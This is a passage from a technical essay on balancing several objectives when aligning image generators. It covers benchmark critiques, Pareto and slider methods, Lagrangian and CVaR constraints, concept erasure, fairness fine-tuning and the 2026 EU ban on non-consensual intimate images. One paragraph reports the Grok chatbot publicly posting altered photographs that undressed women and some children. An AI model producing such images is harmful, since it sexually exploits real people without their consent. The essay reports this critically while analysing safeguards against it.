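The measure of cultural sensitivity depends on how a language model describes a culture. For the prompt "Images of Vikings", the model wrote five detailed prompts about braids, fur cloaks, longships and other Nordic features. Across five pictures, the score rose from 0.65 to 0.90 as more of these features appeared. However, the caption describes the ethnically varied Vikings at the low-scoring end as the culturally sensitive ones. Historical accuracy and variety conflict here, as they did for Gemini, but Das and colleagues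 count both as sensitivity.

Das and colleagues include verifiability to limit misinformation, such as a false picture of the Pentagon on fire. Their formula counts a picture as verifiable if it resembles what Google Image Search finds. Resemblance to other pictures can't establish whether an event happened, so a convincing fake should score well, particularly if copies have already spread online. Yet they report the worst loss, 0.80, for the most realistic picture and the best, 0.12, for an abstract one. These figures fit the aim of limiting misinformation better than they fit the formula.

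### How they built and tested the benchmark

Das and colleagues took prompts from public datasets of captions, fact-checked claims and memes, and generated ten pictures for each with Stable Diffusion XL and Midjourney 6. Two vision-language models, GPT-4o and LLaVA, scored the pictures from 1 to 5. The researchers kept a picture only if both models gave it at least 3 on the same criterion. Ten people then reviewed the roughly 50,000 remaining pictures and discarded those with faults such as distortion, leaving 40,000.

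The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.83 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The main text bases this figure on 5,000 pictures that all ten people judged, but a later passage mentions 500. The models had already removed pictures on which they disagreed with each other, and these probably included many that people would dispute. If people agree 95% of the time on 60 clear pictures and 55% of the time on 40 contested ones, overall agreement is 79%. Removing the contested pictures raises it to 95%, though people still disagree about them as much as before. The kappa is therefore weak evidence about hard cases, and raters agree much less when they judge whether a picture is harmful.

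The appendix describes using the formulas above, instead of the two models' ratings, to select pictures for originality, verifiability and cultural sensitivity. The same formulas are also the training goals, so the benchmark can't independently test whether the formulas measure those qualities.

To show that the goals conflict, Das and colleagues trained six models with ordinary DPO, each on one goal:

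| Goal used for training (each rose 40%) | Other goals that rose | Goals that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Artistic freedom | Originality 25%, faithfulness 22% | Verifiability 35%, cultural sensitivity 30% |
| Faithfulness | Originality 10%, emotional impact 5% | Artistic freedom 10% |
| Emotional impact | Artistic freedom 15% | Faithfulness 20%, cultural sensitivity 10% |
| Originality | None reported | Cultural sensitivity 25%, verifiability 15% |
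| Cultural sensitivity | None reported | Verifiability 30%, originality 20%, artistic freedom 15% |
| Verifiability | None reported | Cultural sensitivity 30%, originality 25%, emotional impact 15%, faithfulness 10% |

The pattern doesn't match the six pairs well. Training for artistic freedom raised faithfulness, its supposed opposite, even though the freedom measure gives higher scores to images that are further from the prompt. Training for either cultural sensitivity or verifiability lowered the other by 30%, yet the benchmark doesn't pair them. The table still supports the general warning that training for one goal can damage others. Its exact figures deserve less trust, because Das and colleagues give no margins of error and don't explain why all six gains are exactly 40%.

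In its abstract, the conference version, *YinYang-Align* (2025), reports superior alignment on all the objectives. Its main figures for CAO are gains of 10% in artistic freedom and 44% in cultural sensitivity. It compares these with the model trained only for artistic freedom, which gained 40% on that goal and lost 30% on cultural sensitivity. A method that trains on both goals should beat that model on cultural sensitivity, which the model was not trained for. A fairer baseline would be ordinary DPO on a plain weighted sum of all the goals, which could show whether the preference terms, the regulariser and the Jacobian contribute anything. Without that comparison, the results support training on several goals at once but not CAO in particular.

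### How CAO sets its weights

The appendix contains rules for setting α and ω. Training starts with equal weights, then shifts α towards whichever side of a pair is doing worse and ω towards pairs that perform poorly on validation data. These rules treat two goals as balanced when their numbers are similar, but whether the numbers are similar depends on the units. A developer who thinks cultural sensitivity should count for more than artistic freedom gets no help in deciding how much more.

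The tests of different weights have the same limitation. Das and colleagues found a "trade-off deviation" of 0.05 with equal weights and 0.15 when they raised ω to 0.5. This deviation is the difference between the scores on primary and secondary objectives. Balanced weights will tend to do better on such a measure, so the result can't show that balance is the right policy.

They also propose letting users set the weights with sliders. In their example, the six sliders are set to 67, 55, 75, 66, 72 and 63, and dividing each by the total of 398 gives weights between 14% and 19%. Setting every slider to 100 therefore has the same effect as setting them all to 10. The resulting sum includes only the first goal in each pair, so artistic freedom, which had a third of the weight under the earlier formula, now has none.

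Das and colleagues acknowledge that CAO assumes weighted trade-offs can reconcile every conflict, and that some conflicts, such as one between emotional impact and cultural sensitivity, may be impossible to reconcile in some contexts. This is a serious concession because CAO is built on weighted sums.

### Putting off the choice of weights

In May 2026, Lamba and colleagues still listed alignment to several goals among the field's open problems. Several methods avoid fixing the weights at the start, but each still requires that choice to be made elsewhere.

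Parrot, a method from 2024, selects pictures instead of adding up their scores. It generates a batch, picks out the pictures that are Pareto-optimal across all the rewards, and uses these for reinforcement learning. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* notes that Parrot also refines the prompt with a separate network. In the three-picture example, a rule that keeps every Pareto-optimal picture would keep all three, including B, which a weighted sum discards. But Pareto-optimality doesn't determine how often the generator should draw each one. According to Golan and colleagues, Parrot ends with one fixed trade-off, so training has set the proportions even though nobody specified them.

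Calibrated preference optimisation (CaPO), from 2025, applies a similar idea to DPO. It first calibrates the rewards, then chooses training pairs from the Pareto frontiers across several reward models and trains on them with a single DPO objective. Calibration makes rewards with different units comparable, but CaPO also produces a generator with a single trade-off, so a developer has to retrain it to change the balance.

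With rewarded soups, the developer can choose the weights after training. The developer fine-tunes one copy of the generator for each reward, then mixes the copies by taking a weighted average of their parameters, so a mixture of 70% and 30% needs no further training. However, the developer has to train and store a copy for every goal, and a mixture of two networks isn't guaranteed to lie on the Pareto frontier, even if both originals do.

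Golan and colleagues' ParetoSlider needs only one network, which takes the weights as input alongside the prompt. During training, the program draws a random set of weights for each prompt, generates a group of pictures with them, and standardises each reward within the group. It then calculates a separate training loss for each reward and combines the losses using those weights. Afterwards, a user can move a slider between, say, a photograph and a sketch. Golan and colleagues tested the method on image generation, image editing and video generation. They report that the single network matched or beat separate networks trained for fixed trade-offs.

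ParetoSlider aims for the highest weighted sum at each position of the slider, so it has the same problem with picture B. Moving the slider would make A more common and C less common, and the average scores would change smoothly while B, the compromise, stayed rare. The published pictures, however, change gradually from photograph to sketch. This may be because intermediate pictures score well on both of those goals, or because training stopped short of the extremes. Developers can check whether compromises are rare for other goals by looking at the scores of individual pictures as well as the averages.

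A majority vote avoids explicit weights. *BalancedDPO* describes a version of DPO in which several metrics vote on which of two pictures is better. Rescaling a metric can't change its vote, but the vote also ignores the size of a difference, so two metrics with slight preferences can outvote a third that detects a serious fault. The number of metrics for each goal also acts as a hidden weight. A developer who adds a second beauty score gives beauty two votes, and preference scores that share a bias towards attractive faces would vote together. Majority preferences can also form a cycle. If three metrics rank three pictures as A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B, the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and no single score can represent those choices.

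Other methods change the weights during training. *APEX* (2026) sets priorities among four goals according to how much each can still improve, how much it conflicts with the others and how much progress it still needs. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, this raised PickScore by 1.31, DeQA (an image-quality score) by 0.35 and an aesthetic score by 0.53, while accuracy at drawing text remained competitive. These gains are in different units, so their sizes don't show which goal benefited most. The weights also depend on what training can improve, which may have little to do with what matters most to people.

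Sliders at least let someone choose the balance openly. The user should clearly be the one to choose between a photograph and a sketch, but it's less clear who should choose when the second goal protects somebody else. A user who lowers the setting for respect toward the people shown gets a picture closer to the request, but it harms the people it demeans, who have no say in the setting.

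## Setting limits: constraints and the removal of content

In a weighted sum, a high enough score on one goal can offset any failure on another. When the second goal protects someone other than the user, a developer may prefer a constraint, a limit the generator must stay within no matter how much reward it would gain by exceeding it. The developer then has to decide how many harmful images are too many, instead of how much beauty makes up for one. A limit such as "no more than 5% of images" is easier to debate than a weight of 0.2, which few people could interpret.

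### The price of keeping to a limit

Give each image a cost $h(x,c)$, a number that is higher for more harmful images. The constrained objective is the familiar one with a condition attached:

$$\max_p\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x,c)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[h(x,c)]\le\tau$$

The usual way to solve it is to put a price on harm. If each unit of cost takes λ off the reward, the best distribution is the same exponential tilt as before, with a net reward in the exponent:

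$$p_\lambda(x\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z}\;p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,c)-\lambda\,h(x,c)}{\beta}\right)$$

The weight λ is called the multiplier. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) apply this method to language models and prove that the average cost never rises as λ increases. A computer can therefore find the right multiplier by binary search, repeatedly trying a value, checking whether the average cost is above or below the limit, and discarding the half of the range that can't contain the answer.

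Suppose 20% of the reference model's images for some prompt are risky. Risky images have a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, all other images have 0 for both, and β = 1. Alignment with no limit raises the odds of a risky image from 0.25 to $0.25\times e$, which doubles the risky share to about 40%. A limit of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, so λ has to satisfy $0.25\,e^{1-\lambda}=1/19$, which gives λ ≈ 2.56.

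| Limit on the risky share | Multiplier λ |
|---|---|
| No limit (the share is 40%) | 0 |
| 20% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 2.56 |
| 1% | 4.21 |
| 0.1% | 6.52 |
| One in a million | 13.4 |
| Zero | Infinite |

Each tenfold cut in the share adds about 2.3 to the multiplier, and no finite multiplier brings the share to zero, because an exponential is never zero. Chittepu and colleagues face the same problem in a more general form. The best multiplier may not be finite, so they search only up to a chosen maximum.

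In training, the program can adjust λ as it goes. After each round it measures the average cost and applies

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\text{average cost}-\tau)\big)$$

where η is a step size. In the example, with η = 4 and λ starting at 0, the first round finds a risky share of 40% and raises λ to 1.42. The share drops to 14%, λ rises to 1.78, the share drops to 10%, and the two continue towards 2.56 and 5%. Real training is less orderly. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, study robot control, where inaccurate estimates of cost make the multiplier swing up and down and destabilise the whole process. They steady it by adding a quadratic penalty near the limit, which leaves the best solution unchanged.

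For any fixed λ, the constrained objective is a weighted sum, so some weighting can reach any result that a constraint can. But when circumstances change, a constraint keeps the limit fixed and adjusts the multiplier to meet it. If a new reference model draws risky images 40% of the time instead of 20%, a developer who keeps the 5% limit gets a new multiplier of 3.54, whereas keeping the old weight of 2.56 would let the risky share rise to 12%.

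The limit applies only to the measured cost. Suppose the classifier that assigns the cost misses a quarter of the risky images in the example, so that 15% of the reference model's images are risky and caught, and 5% are risky and missed. The missed images still have a reward of 1 but are now assigned no cost. Training until the measured share of risky images is 5% leaves a true share of 19%, and the classifier misses nearly three quarters of those images.

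### Constraints in the training of image generators

Two related papers test constraints on diffusion models. In the earlier one, Khalafi, Ding and Ribeiro (2024), in *Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training*, limit how far the generator may be from chosen sets of images. Training fits the whole dataset $q$ while keeping the KL divergence from each chosen set $q^i$ to the generator below a threshold $b_i$. With perfect training, the result is a mixture,

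$$p^*=\frac{q+\sum_i\lambda_i\,q^i}{1+\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

so each multiplier says how many extra helpings of a set the generator needs. One of their datasets, Celeb-A, contains photographs of celebrities, 42% of them labelled male. If the chosen set is the male photographs, a multiplier of 0.16 raises their share to $0.58/1.16$, or 50%, and the threshold that produces this is $\log 2$, about 0.69. In practice the limit applies to a denoising error, which also depends on how varied the chosen images are, so the developer can't simply read a percentage off it.

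Khalafi and colleagues tested the method on faces, handwritten digits and ten classes of object. In each case, the generator produced images of the scarce group more often than without constraints. The score for distance from real images also improved, falling from 19.6 to 11.6 for faces and from 36.0 to 27.3 for objects. None of these generators took a written prompt. The constraint can require the generator to cover a set of images, but not to avoid one.

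Khalafi, Hounie and colleagues do use prompts in their later paper, *Composition and Alignment of Diffusion Models using Constrained Learning* (2025). Instead of maximising a reward, they look for the distribution that stays closest to the reference model while its average on each reward meets a set minimum. Training stops pushing a reward up once its average reaches the minimum, which should leave less room for over-optimisation than maximising the reward would.

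They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 by backpropagating rewards through the sampler, as AlignProp does, and updated the multipliers during training. In one experiment they trained on MPS, one of the preference scores found to favour attractive faces. Optimising it alone produced garish, high-contrast pictures. When they added penalties for saturation and contrast with equal weights, the generator satisfied the penalties, but its MPS score fell below its starting value. With constraints, it improved on MPS and limited the artefacts, although the solution was only "near feasible", meaning it came close to the limits without fully meeting them. In a second experiment with several preference scores, equal weights raised one score but did little for HPS. Constraints raised all of them by the required amount, with less drift from the reference model.

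The comparison somewhat favors constraints, because equal weights are a poor choice when some rewards are harder to raise than others. A developer with enough patience could have found the right weights by trial and error. The experiments support the claim that constraints produce workable weights without that search. They provide little evidence about ethical limits, since Khalafi and colleagues constrained saturation, contrast and beauty, which software measures more easily than harm.

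The same paper also combines several generators into one by minimising the largest KL divergence from the new generator to any of the originals. The solution is a weighted product of the original distributions, so an image has zero probability in the product if any one of them gives it zero probability. In theory, combining a capable generator with one that never draws the forbidden content would therefore rule that content out completely. In tests on pairs of prompts such as "a pineapple" and "a volcano", the method made it less likely that one object would be left out, but the gain over equal weights was small (22.9 against 22.7 on the CLIP score of the worse-matched prompt). The tests also used an approximation, because sampling from the exact product would have taken too much computation.

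### An average can hide the worst images

The limits so far apply to averages. Suppose a developer allows an average harm score of 0.01. A million mildly tasteless images that score 0.01 each meet that limit. So do 990,000 harmless images that score 0 together with 10,000 grave ones that score 1 each. The objective treats these two outcomes as equal.

In other fields this is an advantage. In *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference*, Hadou, Uslu and Ribeiro (2026) generate power settings for wireless networks where no single setting serves every user well. Alternating between settings gives every user an adequate average speed, because fast periods make up for slow ones. Their sampler updates the multiplier at every denoising step, using a batch of samples that share it, so that some samples can compensate for others. Harm to people doesn't cancel out like this when each image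 may show a different person.

Averages also hide differences between prompts. A risky share of 5% over all prompts may mean 50% for one prompt in ten and none for the rest. In the earlier three-picture example, a minimum of 0.45 on each goal leads to the compromise picture B only if every picture must meet it, since a generator that alternates between A and C meets it on average.

A developer could count each grave image as 100 toward the limit instead of 1, which would put the second generator far over it. But someone would have to decide that one grave image is as bad as 10,000 tasteless ones, and constraints were supposed to avoid that kind of exchange rate.

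### Limits on the tail

Another reply is to limit the average cost of the worst images only. Insurers and banks have long used such a measure, the conditional value-at-risk or CVaR. For a level $q$ it is the average cost among the worst $1-q$ of outcomes, and it can be computed as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q=\min_s\left\{s+\frac{1}{1-q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(h-s,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

At the minimum, $s$ is the cost that separates the worst cases from the rest. For a million images, the measure gives:

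| Costs of the images | Average | Worst 20% | Worst 1% | Worst 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 at 1, the rest 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 at 1, the rest 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 1 |

A limit of 0.02 on the worst 1% accepts the generator with the tasteless images and rejects the one with 10,000 grave images. It also accepts the third generator, because its 100 grave images make up only a hundredth of that 1%. Whatever fraction is chosen, a small enough number of grave images will pass. At OpenAI's reported volume of 3 billion images a week, even the worst 0.01% is 300,000 images. Software would have to find and score them correctly for the limit to work.

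*Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Liang and Yu, October 2026) applies CVaR to image generation without retraining the generator. Its objective adds the average cost, the CVaR and a KL penalty, so it penalizes a bad tail rather than capping it. Once the threshold $s$ is fixed, the tail term becomes an ordinary cost for each image. If only the worst 20% counts, this term multiplies every unit of cost above $s$ by five and ignores differences below $s$. To find the best $s$, the program tests two values, discards the third of the range that can't contain the best one, and repeats. Because the objective can have several dips as $s$ varies, Liang and Yu add a quadratic term that gives it a single lowest point.

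To generate an image, the program draws several candidates at each denoising step, estimates the final cost of each, and favours those likely to end up cheap. For pictures of cats from Stable Diffusion 1.5, Liang and Yu used two rewards:

| Sampler | Compressibility, average | Compressibility, worst fifth | Aesthetic score, average | Aesthetic score, worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | −96.0 | −123.4 | 5.88 | 5.46 |
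| Steering by average reward | −73.0 | −89.7 | 5.92 | 5.52 |
| Steering with CVaR | −67.1 | −78.4 | 5.93 | 5.53 |

Higher values are better throughout. The tail improved clearly for compressibility and barely for the aesthetic score. The average also improved, although Liang and Yu say the method doesn't guarantee this. They didn't test any measure of harm.

Their paper also proves a bound on the distance between the sampler's output and the ideal distribution when the program estimates costs from a finite number of samples. The proof assumes that costs have known upper and lower limits, that a simple family of regressions can represent the quantities the program must estimate, and that each step samples exactly from the tilted probabilities. The bound contains a factor that grows very fast as the tail gets thinner. If costs run from 0 to 1, the KL penalty has strength 1 and only the tail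 counts, this factor is $e^5$, or about 148, for the worst 20% of images. For the worst 1% it is $e^{100}$, a number with 44 digits. The guarantee is therefore of little practical use for rare, grave images, although the method itself may still help with them. It also covers only closeness to the chosen target, which may itself contain harmful images even if the generator matches it exactly.

### When limits conflict

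The theory behind multipliers requires that at least one possible generator satisfy all the limits, and most versions require that it do so with some margin. Khalafi and colleagues state this assumption in both papers, but a developer who takes limits from several departments, or from several countries' laws, can't be sure that it holds.

Under their mixture formula, if two required sets of images don't overlap and each has a threshold of 0.5, each set must make up at least $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%, of the output. The two constraints can't both be met, because the shares would add up to at least 121%.

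Conflicts can also come from a poor measure. Suppose the generator is answering prompts from a medical textbook, and the software that detects nudity flags every accurate picture of the body. One limit allows at most 5% of the pictures to be flagged, and another requires at least 60% to be accurate. No generator can meet both limits, so the update rule raises both multipliers in every round, indefinitely. Because the multipliers push in opposite directions, the share of accurate pictures settles at 32.5%, which misses each limit by 27.5 points.

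Nobody chose this compromise. If the programmer happens to use a step size twice as large for the nudity limit, the accurate share settles at 23.3% instead. A technical setting with no apparent ethical content has replaced a decision about whether medical accuracy matters more than avoiding nudity. A multiplier that keeps rising is a useful warning of such a conflict, and it is better to stop and have someone decide which limit to relax. In this case, the most likely answer is to fix the measure so that it recognises anatomical drawings.

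### Concept erasure

Some content is so harmful that a generator should never produce it. As the first table shows, a penalty can't ensure this. A filter can block the images it recognises, but anyone who downloads an open generator can remove the filter. Developers have therefore tried to remove the content from the network itself, an approach called concept erasure.

An influential early method comes from Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023). It needs no images, only a phrase for the concept, such as "nudity" or the name of a painter. Write $\varepsilon_0$ for the noise prediction of the original network, which stays frozen, and $\varepsilon_\theta$ for that of the copy in training. With $c$ as the phrase, the loss is

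$$\Big\|\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\Big[\varepsilon_0(x_t,t)-\gamma\big(\varepsilon_0(x_t,t,c)-\varepsilon_0(x_t,t)\big)\Big]\;\Big\|^2$$

The difference in the round brackets is what the phrase adds to the prediction. Classifier-free guidance amplifies this difference, while erasure trains the network to subtract it from the prediction made without the phrase. If, for some pixel, the original network predicts 0.2 without the phrase and 0.5 with it, then at γ = 1 the new target is 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1. After training, the phrase steers the picture away from the content it used to produce.

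The target distribution for the phrase is the original distribution divided by $p(c\mid x)^\gamma$, where $p(c\mid x)$ is how strongly the original network associates image $x$ with the phrase. At γ = 1, the probability of an image with an association of 0.9 falls by a factor of 90 relative to that of an image with an association of 0.01, but it doesn't reach zero. The loss also doesn't measure how many forbidden images the generator makes. Training changes the response to a phrase, in the hope that the content will disappear under other wordings as well.

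Nothing in this loss protects neighbouring content either. All prompts pass through the same network, so changing its response to "nudity" can also change its response to prompts about breastfeeding or Renaissance sculpture. Amara, Humayun and colleagues tested for such damage in *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), using more than 100 concepts. They found that erasing a concept often suppressed or distorted others that looked like it, were related to it in meaning, or were commonly named together with it. A test that checks only whether the target is gone and whether unrelated pictures still look good would miss this damage.

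A developer could limit the damage from erasing a concept by adding a constraint that sets a minimum quality for a list of related subjects. The developer would have to write that list, and the erasure and quality requirements can conflict when they cover the same images, as they do with medical pictures. Further training or an unusual prompt can also bring erased content back.

### The EU ban on intimate images without consent

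European lawmakers recently set a limit of this absolute kind by amending the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (EUR-Lex, 2026), is dated 8 July 2026. It came into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It mostly simplifies and postpones existing duties, but also adds two prohibitions, which apply from 2 December 2026.

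The first prohibition covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit conduct, without that person's explicit consent. The second covers child sexual abuse material. A summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), notes that the second prohibition allows a "without right" defence under national law. *EU AI Act prohibited practices* adds that systems already on the market are not exempt.

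According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by another law firm, the ban wasn't in the European Commission's proposal of November 2025, and the Council, which represents the member states, introduced it in March 2026 while Parliament was adding a similar one. Between those dates, there was a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In early January, users of the social network X asked Grok to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared in bikinis or less, and Grok posted the results publicly. xAI restricted the feature after governments in several countries objected.

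PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* describes companies' obligations under the ban that Parliament and Council agreed in May. A provider may not put a system on the EU market for the purpose of creating such content or "without reasonable safety measures" to prevent it. A deployer, meaning an organisation or person that uses the system, may not use it for that purpose. Cuatrecasas notes that the final text describes the circumstances in more detail than either institution's earlier position, and Orrick's summary confirms that the ban also covers systems not designed for these images.

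For a general-purpose image generator, the second of these duties is the important one. It concerns the precautions the provider took and, unlike the objectives in this section, sets no limit on an average, tail or share of images. On the May wording, a single forbidden image therefore wouldn't automatically prove a breach, and a low failure rate wouldn't automatically be a defence. A provider can use constraints, erasure and filters as precautions, and measured failure rates as evidence for them, but regulators and courts still decide what is "reasonable".

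Defining the forbidden image is harder when its legality depends on consent. Suppose two people each upload a photograph and ask for a nude version. The person in one photograph has agreed in writing, and the person in the other knows nothing about it. The prompts and the finished pictures could be identical, so a cost $h(x,c)$ would have to give them the same number, as with the picture of a flooded high street, yet here the law permits one and forbids the other. A claim of consent in the prompt isn't much use, since anyone can type it.

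Other parts of the definition are easier to measure. Cuatrecasas explains that, under the final text, altering existing material doesn't count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of the intimate parts shown nor changes the nature of the sexual activity. Correcting the colours of an intimate photograph would therefore be allowed. Software can check this by comparing the output with the uploaded original, but not from the output alone. Whether a person is identifiable is moderately hard to measure. An uploaded photograph or a name in the prompt is strong evidence, but an invented face may happen to resemble somebody the provider has never heard of.

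One way a provider can respond to the problem of consent is to establish it with information from outside the picture, for example by checking the identity of the person shown and recording an agreement that she can withdraw. The cost function then becomes $h(x,c,k)$, where $k$ is the consent record. This is more accurate, but it requires the service to hold sensitive data about people who may want nothing to do with it, and it's hardly possible for a generator that users download and run on their own computers.

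The other is to refuse all realistic intimate images of real people, with or without consent. If 900 of every 1,000 such requests lacked consent, this rule would stop all 900 but also refuse 100 lawful ones. The case for refusal doesn't depend much on these invented numbers, because being denied a lawful picture is an inconvenience, while having one made without her consent subjects a person to what is described in the regulation's recitals as sexual violence. Blocking every picture of a flooded street because a few users want to spread a false rumour would be much harder to justify.

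The rule that software can apply differs from the one lawmakers wrote, and it can be too narrow as well as too broad. Many of the Grok pictures showed women in bikinis. Such a picture may not show "intimate parts", although the woman in it can equally object that she did not consent. A provider that extends the refusal to any edit that removes clothing from a real person will protect her too, but will also refuse a swimwear shop that wants to show its own models in this year's range.

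## Setting proportions across many images: fairness targets

A single picture of a doctor shows only one person, so imbalance appears only across many pictures. When *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* tested Midjourney, the generator drew a woman for 11 of 67 occupations, including nurse and dental hygienist. Women hold 87.3% and 95.0% of those jobs in the United States, respectively, so each of those pictures is a reasonable guess at a typical worker. But women appeared for only 16% of the occupations, although they hold 47.1% of all American jobs.

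The rewards and costs in earlier sections mostly score one picture at a time, so they can't measure proportions across many pictures. A developer who wants to control those proportions needs a target distribution, which states how often each value of some attribute should appear in a set of pictures.

### Why a fixed bonus fails

A developer might still try to do this with an ordinary reward, by adding a bonus $b$ to every picture that shows a woman. Under the KL-penalised objective, the bonus multiplies the odds of a woman by $e^{b/\beta}$. As calculated earlier, moving from 90% men to equal shares takes a bonus of $\beta\log 9$, which is about 0.22 when β = 0.1. The same bonus does something quite different to other prompts:

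| Women under the reference model | Women after a bonus of 0.22 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 87% | 98% |

The bonus is too small to correct the most lopsided prompt, and it makes a balanced prompt as lopsided as the original problem. It also nearly eliminates men from the images for a prompt that already produced few of them.

The right bonus depends on the prompt. If group $k$ has share $s_k$ under the reference model and target share $t_k$, a bonus of $\beta\log(t_k/s_k)$ multiplies the probability of every picture of that group by $t_k/s_k$, which meets the target exactly. The resulting distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model of any that meets the target. In the 90/10 example, women get a bonus of 0.16 and men a penalty of 0.06, again a difference of 0.22.

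To use this formula, a developer would have to measure $s_k$ for every prompt that users might type. Most practical methods instead generate a batch of pictures, measure its proportions, and correct the generator accordingly.

### Matching a batch to a target

*Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known method of this kind. In each round of training, the image generator produces a batch of pictures for one prompt. An attribute classifier then estimates the probability that each face belongs to each class of an attribute, such as perceived gender. Finally, the program assigns each picture the class it should have for the batch to match the target proportions, while changing the pictures as little as possible.

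This is a small optimal transport problem, which means finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. The cost of assigning a picture to a class is the distance between the classifier's probabilities and complete certainty about that class. Take four pictures and a target of half women and half men:

| Picture | Classifier's probability of "woman" | Class if exactly half must be women | Chance of "woman" with randomly drawn targets |
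|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Woman | 94% |
| 2 | 0.40 | Woman | 69% |
| 3 | 0.20 | Man | 31% |
| 4 | 0.05 | Man | 6% |

The assignment that requires the least change makes pictures 1 and 2 women. Only picture 2 has to change, because it currently looks more like a man. Choosing picture 4 instead would also give two women, but would require changing a face that the classifier classifies as almost certainly male.

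Four draws from a balanced generator often don't split evenly, so Shen and colleagues don't require an even split. They draw the four target classes at random from the target distribution, find the assignment that requires the least total change, and average over all possible draws. Picture 2 is assigned "woman" whenever at least two of the four draws are "woman", which happens 69% of the time. The program trains a picture towards its likelier class only if that chance exceeds a threshold, which was 0.8 for gender. In a batch of four, pictures 2 and 3 would fall below the threshold, so nothing would be corrected. The actual batches had 24 pictures. The ten likeliest women and the ten likeliest men receive a class, and the four in between don't. If a batch starts with two women, eight apparent men get the class "woman".

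The distributional alignment loss is the ordinary classification error against these assigned classes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\frac1N\sum_{i:\,c_i\ge C}-\log h_{y_i}(x_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the class assigned to picture $x_i$, $h_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the classifier's probability for that class, $c_i$ is the confidence in the assignment, and $C$ is the threshold.

Lowering this loss alone could ruin the rest of the picture. The program therefore also generates each picture with the original network, from the same starting noise, and penalises differences between the two versions. It measures these differences with two image-recognition networks, CLIP and DINO. The penalty is strongest for pictures that already have the right class. It is weaker for the others, and weakest on the face, which has to change. Another term keeps each face close to a real photograph of a face.

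The gradient has to pass backwards through the whole sampler, as in AlignProp. Shen and colleagues found that the exact gradient grows exponentially with the number of sampling steps, and in a simple test, training with it brought no improvement after 1,000 iterations. Training worked after they dropped the terms for how each step's prediction affects later ones and gave every step equal weight.

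### How far the gaps narrowed

Shen and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others. They used two gender classes and four race classes: Black, Indian, Asian, and a combined class for White, Middle Eastern and Latino faces. They measured the difference between two groups' shares, averaged over all pairs of groups.

| Training | Gender gap | Race gap | Gap across the eight combinations |
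|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Gender only | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Race only | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Gender and race together | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Largest possible gap | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The bottom row, calculated from the formula, shows that the original race gap of 0.42 was worse than it looks. A gender gap of 0.67 means a split of about 84 to 16, and a gap of 0.16 means 58 to 42. With 60 pictures per prompt, even a perfectly balanced generator would show an average gap of about 0.10, so the joint training left little gender imbalance to remove. But training on race alone slightly widened the gender gap, so correcting one attribute doesn't automatically help with another.

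The effect was weaker on prompts unlike the training prompts, which all had the form "a photo of the face of a [occupation], a person". On 40 prompts with more natural wording, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting.", the race gap fell only from 0.39 to 0.30. The lead author also noticed that some pictures looked less smooth and natural after training.

The same method can aim for unequal shares. One experiment aimed for 75% young and 25% old people, divided at about age 40, and equal shares for gender and race. The original generator drew old people in 20.2% of pictures on average, but some occupations were far from that average, and every senator was old. Training for gender and race alone lowered the average to 14.7%. Adding the age target raised it to 24.8%, with most occupations near 25%. Shen and colleagues applied the age target separately within each combination of gender and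 race. Otherwise, the generator could have met all three targets by drawing young white women and old Black men.

### Newer methods

Several recent methods turn batch proportions into rewards for reinforcement learning. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, reward each picture according to how rare its category is in the batch. If $N_k$ of $N$ pictures belong to category $k$, each of them receives roughly

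$$\log\frac{N-N_k}{N_k}$$

In a batch of nine men and one woman, the woman's picture gets a reward of 2.2 and each man's gets −2.2. If women become the majority, the signs reverse. At five and five, every picture gets 0, whereas the fixed bonus remains even when the batch is balanced. With more than two categories, Chen and colleagues subtract the average over categories so that a balanced batch still gets zero.

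Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, reward a set of $k$ pictures for containing a clear example of each category. If category $d$ has probability $q_d$, the expected number of categories in the set is

$$\sum_d\big[1-(1-q_d)^k\big]$$

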